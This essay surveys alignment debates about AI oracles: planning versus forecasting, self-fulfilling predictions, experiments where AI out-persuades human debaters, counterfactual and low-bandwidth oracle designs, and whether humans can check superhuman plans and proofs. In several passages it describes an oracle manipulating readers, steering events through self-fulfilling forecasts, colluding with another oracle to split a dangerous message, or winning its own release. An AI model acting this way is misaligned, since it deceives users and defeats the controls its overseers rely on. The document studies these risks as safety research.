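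Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, asked why the rarity of good plans should matter. Finding a plan that is one in a hundred takes about 7 bits of information, and finding one in ten billion takes about 33, which he did not see as a difference in kind. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that the search could take too long. If judging a plan takes ten hours and one plan in a hundred million is good, finding the first good one takes roughly 100,000 years. Steinhardt replied that judges can compare two bad plans and reward the better one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way, with people judging which of two attempts looked more like one. The method works for backflips because anyone can recognise one, but using it for plans assumes that judges can tell which plan is better even when they cannot foresee what either will cause.

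Ngo also replied to *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, replacing curing cancer with tasks that ranged from beating a chess grandmaster and writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, through founding a billion-dollar company and solving the alignment problem, to taking over the galaxy. An argument of the same form clearly fails for chess, since chess programs search very hard and do no harm, and he was willing to grant that it works for the galaxy. He asked what makes curing cancer one of the dangerous tasks. The commenter DaemonicSigil suggested that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is very hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably settle it. Running a company constantly involves the real world.

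Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, added that chess programs are safe because people can fully describe the moves available to them. A person told to play excellent chess by any means, he argued, would buy a copy of the best program. Ngo agreed, but said he was asking about the first AI able to do a given task, which might be very good at science and comparatively poor at taking over the world. Shah and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement about timing, and nobody in the thread had evidence to settle it.

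### Questions that truth can settle

The best reply to the argument from selection came in 2025, in the LessWrong discussion of the Scientist AI paper by Bengio and colleagues. One commenter had said that an AI is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. Another answered that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes. If people are going to respond differently, a powerful agent has to produce a different output to get the same result. An oracle's outputs depend on something like truth, which stays the same however people respond, so a different response leads to a different result. The commenter set aside self-fulfilling forecasts, which Bengio and colleagues try to avoid with their hypothetical worlds.

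This reply works well for one kind of question and badly for another. Take a forecasting question, "What happens if we do X?" The person asking chose X, and the facts determine the answer. The oracle cannot improve its score by describing a more exciting X. Now take a planning question, "What should we do to get Y?" The facts do not determine an answer until someone decides how to rank the possible actions, and the obvious ranking is by chance of success:

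plan = the X for which P(Y | we do X) is largest.

To find the plan most likely to bring about an outcome Y, a system has to estimate how likely Y is under many different plans and keep the one with the highest probability. Every forecast may be true, and the system may have picked the right one. But nothing about making true forecasts requires ranking plans by Y alone, and the chosen plan may destroy anything that the ranking ignores. An oracle asked for the surest way to end malaria could truthfully describe a plan that also wipes out every insect in the tropics.

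Another commenter in the thread thought that people would probably be fine if some random process connected an oracle's answers to the world, but noted that many want to use the answers directly, for example by asking what code to put in a robot and then putting it there. He wondered whether an oracle trained only for truth could still push the world in some direction when used this way. For planning questions it could, because the question specifies the direction. The commenter who defended oracles accepted that plans bring some agency back, but found them much less worrying than connecting the oracle to the world in a loop.

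A planning question can look like a request for a fact. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* gives the example "How can cancer be cured?" The answer would be a sequence of steps. It could be entirely true and still include steps that involve building an agent to solve the problem.

A carefully designed oracle could still escape much of the optimizer's curse, which comes from taking raw scores at face value. Given how much plans usually vary in quality and how large its own errors usually are, a forecaster can move each score towards the average before comparing them. When quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the correction moves every score halfway to the average, and the winner is then on average exactly as good as predicted. When the plans are all equally good, the corrected scores are all the same and the forecaster reports a tie. The Bayesian method in Scientist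 AI would make this correction automatically if its theories and their weights were right. The correction would remove the false optimism about Y, but the forecast would still leave out everything that nobody asked about.

One commenter in the 2025 discussion doubted that truth determines the answers even to forecasting questions. Several models of the world might fit all the data but give different answers, and a superhuman system could choose among them without anyone noticing. In principle, Scientist AI averages over such models and reports uncertainty where they disagree. The objection applies to a real system that falls short of this design by settling on one model.

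Owners could ask the oracle only for forecasts and supply the plans themselves. If they ask about a thousand plans and pick the best, they still face the optimizer's curse wherever the forecasts contain uncorrected errors. But they can also ask what else each plan would do. The drawback is that the oracle can judge only plans that people have thought of, and people who argue for a pivotal act assume that none of those is strong enough.

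### Four things a planning oracle can output

Commenting on Raemon's post in 2022, Soares argued that a strong plan is too big to write out in advance because the world is large and chaotic. A plan for a long series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result, and many branches would have to include the new theory scientists would form after seeing that result. The practical way to shorten such a plan is to include a reasoner, something that thinks as events unfold, and tell it to run the experiment and work out what the actual results mean.

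He concluded that a planning oracle has four possible outputs:

- It reports that it has found no plan.
- It runs out of memory or time.
- It gives a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold.
- It takes in new observations at each step and gives one action at a time, which by default people cannot make sense of.

Soares wrote that in the first two cases the oracle is about as useful as a rock. If the plan runs a reasoner, people have to make sure that the reasoner does what they want, so the alignment problem has moved to the reasoner. If the oracle gives one action at a time, it is doing an agent's job, and calling it an oracle only soothes people. Soares allowed that a cure for cancer might be an exception, because a huge amount of fast trial and error might find one. He knew of no pivotal act that looked so easy.

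He gave the example of chess, where no oracle could provide a complete set of moves at the start of a game because the opponent's possible replies multiply too quickly. If an opponent has about 30 legal moves at each turn, a full set of answers to ten of their moves has 30¹⁰ entries, roughly 590 trillion. Chess programs avoid this problem by recalculating after every move.

Several commenters thought the illustration was too strong, since a plan does not have to cover every possibility. Richard Korzekwa suspected that instructions short and clear enough to read might give him better than even odds of beating one particular expert once, perhaps by exploiting habits that nobody had noticed in that expert's play. But ShardPhoenix, a casual player, doubted that any instructions could make a beginner beat even a halfway decent opponent, because good chess depends on calculating ahead. Rafael Harth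 wasn't sure that a superintelligence's book would fail even against Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, if the book steered Carlsen into lines where he had little choice.

Martin Randall calculated that if Carlsen plays the expected reply 98% of the time, a 40-move line goes according to plan in only about 45% of games. He then searched records of real games for an opening that left the opponent as little choice as possible. After six moves, the game had about a 20% chance of still being on the planned line. Harth gave up on forced lines but still thought that a perfect book might teach chess far better than existing ones do, by introducing a hundred new concepts as useful as the ones players already have. Randall had been sceptical, but changed his mind when another commenter pointed to results showing that machines learn much faster from well-chosen examples.

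Soares conceded that people could plausibly shorten a chess plan without including a full reasoner. But his purpose had been to show that "my AI only generates plans" does not settle much, since one must still ask how the plan got so short, what kind of thinking it involves, and why that thinking should lead to good results.

His list also omits the reasoners that people already have. A plan to negotiate a treaty can include sending an experienced diplomat and letting her judge when to make the concession. This plan relies on a reasoner, but one that nobody has to build, and governments have some experience of which diplomats to trust. The abilities of the people who carry out such a plan limit what it can achieve, though they may do better with its advice than without it. Soares would probably answer that anything people can manage in this way is too weak or too slow to stop every rival.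 He had not found a pivotal act that needs only shallow reactions to events, but he encouraged others to keep looking, provided that their proposals were very specific.

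## Harm from reading an answer and harm from following it

An oracle's answer can do harm just because somebody reads it. A forecast that a bank will fail may lead its customers to withdraw their money, which then makes the bank fail. An answer can also do harm because somebody does what it says, as when a builder follows a faulty drawing and the roof falls in. The builder meant to follow the drawing from the start, so it did not change his mind.

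Two thought experiments separate these hazards. If people read an answer but carry out none of its instructions, any harm comes from reading it. If a clerk who doesn't know the language types the answer into a machine that carries it out, any harm comes from following it. Researchers designed the best-known safe oracles to prevent harm from reading, but these designs do little about harm from following.

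### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose two candidates are running for president and each is sure to get 48% of the vote. The remaining 4% will back whoever a trusted forecast shows in the lead, and will split evenly if it shows a tie or if there is no forecast. If an oracle publishes a forecast that the first candidate will win 52 to 48, that forecast comes true. So does a forecast of the reverse, or of a tie. All three are perfectly accurate, so rewarding accuracy doesn't determine which one the oracle publishes, and any quirk of the system that does determine it also determines who becomes president.

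Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that even a purely predictive AI could in effect be free to choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts. They were also concerned that making the world more predictable might be a good strategy for a system that maximises its long-term accuracy. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who can make sure his forecast is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

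### Text that persuades whether or not it is true

A forecast can influence voters merely because they trust it. A greater worry is that a capable system's text could persuade readers of a view whether or not it is true. The strongest recent evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

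In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something non-political, without telling them whether their partner was human. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policy topics, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

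| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement beyond the control group (points) | Further lead of the AI models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then tried to close the gap. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The debaters improved by about 1 point, which could easily be chance. In another condition, the researchers slowed the AI to a debater's pace, with messages of about 50 words that took a minute and a half to arrive, instead of nearly 300 words in under a second. The slowed AI persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters did.

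Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage to the number of checkable claims it fitted into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including a large experiment in which factual detail mattered more than tailoring messages to the person, though another study found that tailoring helped.

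In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and professional fundraisers by about 7. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero.

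These results apply only loosely to an oracle. The participants were paid volunteers who chatted with strangers, and the most anyone had to give up was £1. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, which an oracle's owners presumably would not do. A committee with months to consider an answer, and experts to check it, might be much harder to sway. But its members could not rely on their sense of whether they were being lied to, and long answers full of claims would be riskier than short ones.

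### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) considered a worst case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead its keepers to release it, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. They looked for a way to reward the oracle so that giving that answer would gain it nothing, and proposed the counterfactual oracle.

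1. The owners ask about a quantity F that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives its answer o, which nobody sees yet.
3. With some small probability, a random event erases the answer.
4. If the event happens, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle according to how close o came.
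5. If the event does not happen, the owners give the oracle a reward of zero, shut it down, and only then read the answer.

The oracle can therefore earn a reward only for answers that nobody reads. If the score is minus the squared error, its expected reward is

P(erasure) × E[−(F − o)² | erasure].

When nobody reads o, changing o cannot change F. The expression is therefore largest when o = E[F | erasure], the average value F would take if nobody read the answer. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero whenever someone reads the answer. In the election example, the oracle forecasts a tie, which is what happens when voters see no forecast.

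The guarantee holds only if the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic system and cares only about its reward for the current question. The owners must also avoid putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle would do best by predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer, and that answer could be self-fulfilling. A commenter on the LessWrong summary by Bengio and colleagues thought that the approach basically breaks down if AI systems collude. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the degree that they make a system blind to the consequences of its answers. It adds that the versions researchers have some idea how to build are less safe than certain versions that nobody knows how to build.

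Even when the design works, the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the prediction can be wrong once its owners read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this error in a small simulation, training a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 with its prediction unread, and the network predicted 6, the company made 7.8 once people read the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on the answers people read. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on the answers people read would have learned to predict 10.5 for the same company, and that prediction would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

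How much the error matters depends on why people asked. An investor who wants to know the actual profit gets the wrong number, but someone who asks for warnings still gets what they need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to become self-negating prophecies. If the oracle forecasts that a dam will burst and engineers repair the dam in response, the error in the forecast does no harm.

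### Forecasts of a world without the oracle

Scientist AI makes its forecasts about hypothetical worlds in which the system is absent or has no influence. This prevents self-fulfilling forecasts in a similar way, and the forecasts lose accuracy for the same reason once people act on them. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge a technical problem. If the imagined world contradicts the training data, the question conditions on something with a probability of zero, so any answer counts as correct. An AI could use that freedom to steer events.

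LawZero's researchers have since tried to recover the lost accuracy in *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). As they describe it, a system that ignores the effects of its forecasts will make systematic errors, but one that takes them into account may have an incentive to choose forecasts that make themselves come true. They propose asking the system conditional questions, such as how likely the first candidate would be to win if it forecast 52 to 48, or if it forecast a tie. If several forecasts would come true, a rule that ignores the consequences could choose among them, for example by picking the one that commits least about the future, which in the election is presumably the tie. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

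Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also let the system model the effects of publishing a forecast. Ordinary program code around the predictor then uses explicit criteria, which people can audit, to choose among the forecasts that would come true if published. If none would, the code can pick one that comes close. These forecasts should be more accurate than forecasts about a world without the system, but somebody has to write the criteria, and in a close election they could decide who wins. Published criteria are still better than a hidden quirk in the system, because the losing side can read them and object.

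### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick from a fixed list of answers that its owners have drawn up. A choice from n answers conveys at most log₂(n) bits of information, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question and 10 bits for a list of 1,024 answers. Even the slowed-down AI in the persuasion experiments wrote 50 words at a time, which carry far more than 10 bits. A choice from the list leaves no room for an argument or for megabytes of instructions.

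The limit holds only if the owners do not combine answers carelessly. Suppose they trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can't verify the first half until they have the second, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. The safe procedure is to verify the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before asking the second anything.

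Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers does not stop its answers from being self-fulfilling, because people still read them. If the question is which of two candidates will win, a one-bit answer can be enough to swing the election. An oracle that names the share most likely to rise may prompt investors to buy it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives it.

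### A plan that is honest, unpersuasive and lethal

Suppose these remedies work perfectly. The owners of an oracle want to save lives in a poor region where people drink dirty water. They list 1,024 ways of supplying water and ask which would prevent the most deaths from diarrhoea within five years. The oracle picks number 612, shallow wells. The answer is true, and the oracle gives no argument for it. The owners had agreed beforehand to build whatever it picked, so it has not persuaded anyone. They drill the wells and deaths from diarrhoea fall, but the groundwater contains arsenic, and twenty years later people begin to die of cancer.

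Something close to this happened in Bangladesh, where people were harmed by following sincere advice from other people, not an oracle. From the 1970s, the government and aid agencies promoted shallow tube wells so that people could stop drinking from ponds full of germs. The standard water tests of the time did not cover arsenic. By the 1990s, researchers had found arsenic in wells across much of the country, and tens of millions of people had been drinking it.

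The low-bandwidth design does not exclude number 612. Its list leaves out answers that might lead to the oracle's release, so every entry is safe to read but not necessarily safe to follow. An honest forecast doesn't help either, because the owners asked only about diarrhoea. Searching through many plans would increase the danger if the search favoured plans with side effects the owners hadn't asked about.

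The counterfactual design has another difficulty with plans. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment after an erasure. The owners can do this with a treatment they chose themselves. But if the oracle devises the plan, scoring it by its results after an erasure requires a machine to carry it out without anyone having read it. The oracle's answer would then change the world even after an erasure, and the argument that the oracle has nothing to gain from manipulation would no longer hold.

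Owners who have asked an oracle for a plan to stop their rivals already want to follow it, so the oracle does not need to persuade them and scepticism would not protect them. Persuasion matters more when readers are reluctant, because their doubts may be the last thing preventing a bad plan from being carried out.

LawZero's design is the only remedy discussed here that accounts for what happens after people act on an answer. It applies Scientist AI's guardrail to the system's own answers and withholds any that look too risky to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. The system then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure will cause an outcome its designers have listed as harmful, so it returns no prediction. The withheld answer was honest and was not meant to persuade,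 and it was dangerous only because of what the user could do with it.

The same check would have stopped the wells only if the designers had listed slow poisoning as a harm and the data had given some reason to suspect arsenic. The safety proof by Bengio and colleagues does not cover this case. It concerns misaligned predictors and excludes both deliberate misuse and harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. They treat whether the data contain enough information for the system to recognise the relevant hazards as a separate question.

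## Whether a plan strong enough to stop rivals can be checked

The argument against oracles is that people could not have devised a plan strong enough to stop every rival, so they cannot tell what else it will do. That inference would fail if they could check, before following the plan, whether it does what they want without also doing something terrible.

### Devising, understanding and foreseeing

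Devising a plan, understanding its steps and foreseeing its effects are separate abilities, and a person can have any one of them without the others. Most people who understand Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes could not have devised it. Doctors began giving patients aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not discover how it worked until 1971. Doctors could foresee its main effects before then because they had watched a great many people take it.

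Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, are the hard case for anyone who relies on understanding. In 1930 Thomas Midgley, who led the work on them, showed an audience of chemists how safe they seemed by inhaling the gas and blowing out a candle with it. The chemists knew why it was so harmless, which is that hardly anything near the ground can break its chemical bonds. But the same stability lets the gas drift for years until it reaches the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms that destroy ozone:

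Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

A molecule of the most common of these refrigerants has five atoms, and a competent chemist in 1930 could have fully understood how to make and use it. To foresee the harm, someone had to ask where the gas would go after leaking from millions of refrigerators for forty years. When scientists did ask in 1974, their models predicted only a gradual loss of ozone. In 1985 British researchers reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The models had left out icy clouds, and the reactions run much faster on their surfaces. Even so, the harm came slowly enough for governments to limit it.

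The example supports the premise that people cannot foresee everything a plan will cause, and it suggests that a plan's reach matters at least as much as its cleverness.

### Christiano's case that checking is easier

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, answered Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought Yudkowsky was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" to argue that people could not check a pivotal act proposed by an AI. He wrote that in virtually every field of research and development, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

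When a commenter asked for examples from different fields, Christiano gave several. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Software is easier to judge than to write if one can use it, get clear explanations and have good tests. Confirming that quantum mechanics explains known phenomena is easier than coming up with the theory. If one can run experiments on a quantum computer, checking whether it works is far easier than building one. He believed the same about philosophy and ideas for alignment, though he admitted that the evidence there is less objective.

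Others asked whether this holds when the person offering the work wants to deceive. Christiano replied that someone who tries as hard as possible to make AI chips that people will judge useful will typically make useful chips. Making chips that only look useful is possible but much harder. Recognising a good argument that the chips are useless is also easier than designing the deception.

In most of these examples, the checkers can test the result by running the software, repeating the experiment or switching on the quantum computer, and a failure does them little harm. Christiano was less sure about judging a chip from its design alone, where he had less firsthand experience. People reading an oracle's plan are closer to that situation.

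Checking can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive. One commenter gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough to colour any map. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who appears in Raemon's dialogue, disagreed with Christiano in the same discussion. He argued that much of expertise is knowing which questions to ask. Someone who hires a programmer can see that a program runs, but may not think to ask whether other people can modify it later. Tools can prove that a program does what its owner intends, but they need a precise statement of the intention, which Wentworth thought is usually about as hard to write as the program.

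In 2024 his best guess was that this one difference explains most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI. If checking were generally easy, he wrote, it would make sense for people to hand alignment research over to AI systems. He didn't believe it was, and his evidence came from things he owned. He expected that if he researched anything he had bought in depth, such as his keyboard, refrigerator or desk, he would find it was bad in some way he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. His neck has often been sore because his chair and screen were badly positioned, but he adjusts to the angle without thinking, and the pain comes much later.

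He also criticised an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much work computations require. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve, and people often take this as evidence that checking is generally easier than solving. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is easier to check than to do. Another is writing the code for a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years, although anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

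Wentworth answered that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is much less impressive that checking is easier than solving for those problems. Choosing the refrigerator that best serves his own long-term values is not a problem of this kind, because he cannot write down the test that the best refrigerator would pass. Even a mathematical proof that one refrigerator was best would not help him, since he could not tell whether it made the right assumptions about his values. Similarly, in the Instagram example, a visitor can see that the site loads but not whether it keeps private messages private.

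Several readers thought that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view. One pointed out that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is easy, whereas Christiano claimed only that checking is easier than devising. Hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against Christiano only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than finding the flaws. Another said Christiano thinks hiring is difficult because it is hard to verify that someone is good at their job. Christiano, who had joined the US government and withdrawn from public debate about AI safety, did not reply. But he had written in 2022 that his point about checking was not part of his central hopes for alignment, so that point seems unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

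Wentworth answered that his argument did not require every important property to be hard to check. If a system has even one property that people need to survive and cannot check, they cannot safely hand over the work.

Whether an oracle's owners can check a plan well enough in time matters more than how hard checking is compared with devising. If, for example, people would need 1,000 years to devise a plan, and checking it took a hundredth of the effort, checking would still take 10 years. Yudkowsky expected the first owners of AGI to have at most two years.

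### Showing that a plan works and showing that it is safe

Part of the disagreement comes from treating two different checks as one. To show that a problem in NP has a solution, it is enough to produce one candidate that passes a test. To show that a plan is safe, people have to rule out harm in every situation that might arise:

solved: there is some w such that w passes the test

safe: for every situation s, following the plan in s causes no catastrophe

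Proving that a plan is safe requires ruling out a bad result in every situation that could arise, whereas one bad situation is enough to prove it unsafe. For the same reason, it is easier to confirm a reported security hole in a program than to confirm that the program has none. If only 100 independent yes-or-no facts about the world affected the outcome, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ situations to check, about 10³⁰. People usually reason about whole groups of situations at once instead, which works to the extent that their theories are right.

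Plans that involve opponents are even harder to check. A commenter on Wentworth's earlier writing noted that to tell whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy for taking over the world, one would have to work through moves and countermoves, as in a board game.

One defence is to refuse any answer that is hard to check. Wentworth argued that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will. A commenter replied that he would reject any program that did not obviously stop and ask for another. This works when many programs that obviously stop would do the job. But if an oracle's owners reject every plan whose effects they cannot work out, they may never receive one strong enough to stop their rivals, and the oracle would then be no more use to them than a rock.

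### Sorting answers by how people can check them

| Kind of answer | How people can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof | A program verifies every step | Whether the theorem is the one they wanted, and what follows from publishing it |
| A design they can test at small scale | Repeated trials, with a chance to stop after each | Effects that appear only with wider use or after many years |
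| A plan whose first real trial is its full use | Calculation, simulation and tests of the parts | How the whole plan behaves in the world |

To rely on a machine-checked proof, people need to trust the program that checks it, but not whoever found it. The program accepts valid arguments and rejects invalid ones, even if the author is dishonest.

Small trials give weaker assurance, but statisticians can calculate how much. If each trial has a probability p of doing harm, the chance that n trials in a row are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after 300 harmless trials we can be fairly confident that the risk is below 1% per trial. The calculation assumes that wider use resembles the trials. Tests on a thousand refrigerators would not have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, because that damage depended on the total amount of gas released.

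When the first real trial is the full use, people have to rely on theory, which can miss dangers that nobody thinks to check. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they correctly calculated that it could not. In 1954 American physicists expected a bomb at Bikini Atoll to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had never questioned their assumption that one form of lithium in its fuel would hardly react. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat more than 100 kilometres away.

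### Where a plan to stop every rival falls

For most plans strong enough to stop every rival, the first real test would be carrying them out. The owners could use a sealed chamber to check, for instance, whether Yudkowsky's GPU-melting machines copy themselves and melt a chip, but testing them in what he called the "full open world containing lots of complicated details" would require releasing them, which would already be carrying out the plan.

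A plan that relies on people has the same difficulty. If the owners shut down one rival as a test, they warn the others. Christiano pointed out that a laboratory with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. Nobody can test in advance how a nuclear-armed state would respond. The act also has to be hard for rivals to undo, so the owners might be unable to undo it if it went wrong.

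A plan for a treaty is easier to check. Governments can begin with inspections of a few sites, find out what the inspectors miss, and withdraw if the terms turn out badly. People can mostly test such a plan at small scale, and the owners could approve it one stage at a time. The right to withdraw makes the treaty safer but less certain to stop every rival.

### What AI mathematics shows

In 2021 Yudkowsky made an exception for machine-checked proofs, telling Ngo that if a pivotal act needed only theorems, it would be the obvious one to pursue. He added that "we wouldn't be out of the woods", because he did not know how to build even a theorem prover without killing everybody. In the same conversation he imagined a shallow system that memorises a vast number of proof patterns and uses them to prove something only mildly beyond human reach.

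AI systems that are not narrow provers have since gone far beyond that. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten new results that an internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, produced in August 2026. OpenAI estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost customers about $2,000 in computing. The model then wrote each argument in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reported that the model found it in about 88 hours and that formalisation and checking took another 17. Wentworth's complaint that formal methods take too much labour is now weaker, at least for mathematics.

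On 6 October, OpenAI announced a much larger collection in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) listed 188 of the papers in his own and neighbouring fields and quoted OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

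OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

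About 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, and the share was still about the same in late November, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) appeared. Human readers have to check the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Another mathematician said a colleague could not understand the paper about one of his favourite problems.

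Human checking is slow. Scientific American noted that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. For a contest between AI systems earlier in 2026, a group of mathematicians paid experts to spend two days together grading AI-written proofs. The magazine quoted an organiser who called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task".

A proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, shows that people can check a result they don't fully understand. OpenAI announced the proof on 26 October, and a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported that the proof runs to about a million lines of Lean. The committee checked that the theorem stated in Lean corresponded to the physical problem. Its members said "we do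 not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version written for human readers.

The mathematician Peter Woit disputed that the theorem was the one OpenAI had claimed. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he argued that it establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem excludes. After the committee released the rest of the material, he wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that one part, which OpenAI had called a completion of the Standard Model of particle physics, leaves out the Higgs field that the model requires. Woit is a severe critic of the whole release, but his objection would hold even if the million lines contained no mistakes. A computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether it is the theorem they asked for.

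On 23 November the rival AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which calculations are inherently hard. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reported that Anthropic's proof had passed three independently written checking programs, but that nobody had yet documented a full review by human mathematicians.

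These results refute one version of the argument against oracles. People can sometimes safely accept an answer that they could not have devised and do not understand, because they can still check it. But mathematics is unusual in having an exact definition of success, and as far as is publicly known, none of the theorems would stop a rival AI project.

One of them might even help the rivals. The day after its VP ≠ VNP proof, OpenAI claimed to have shown that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n tables of numbers grows as n^2.25 and cannot grow more slowly. AI training consists largely of such multiplications. Root.cz noted that faster methods could affect how companies train AI, depending on how well they run on real hardware. If they run well, publishing the theorem would speed up training for every AI developer, an effect that checking the proof in Lean could not reveal.

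### How capable an oracle must be before its plans mislead

If Shah is right that an oracle's plans can cause extinction only once they are too complicated for the people following them to understand, the danger begins above some level of ability. An oracle below that level might still be useful enough to stop rivals.

The chlorofluorocarbon case shows that a simple plan can also mislead everyone who follows it. Shah could answer that he was talking about extinction, and that when a simple plan has effects on that scale, people can usually see them. That seems right for many plans, but a plan to stop every rival has enormous reach from the start. An oversight in it would matter more than the same oversight in a plan for a refrigerator, and a fatal one could go unnoticed in a simpler plan.

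The threshold would protect people only if they noticed when they were near it, and a reader who misses a flaw in a plan feels the same as one who has checked a sound plan. Shah expected AI systems to improve gradually, with their rules of thumb becoming less shallow, and thought that Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. If Shah is right, the owners would find each generation of plans a little harder to check, and could stop asking for plans while they could still follow them. A commenter on Christiano's post worried that with fast progress people might not notice when they passed the limit of what they could check.

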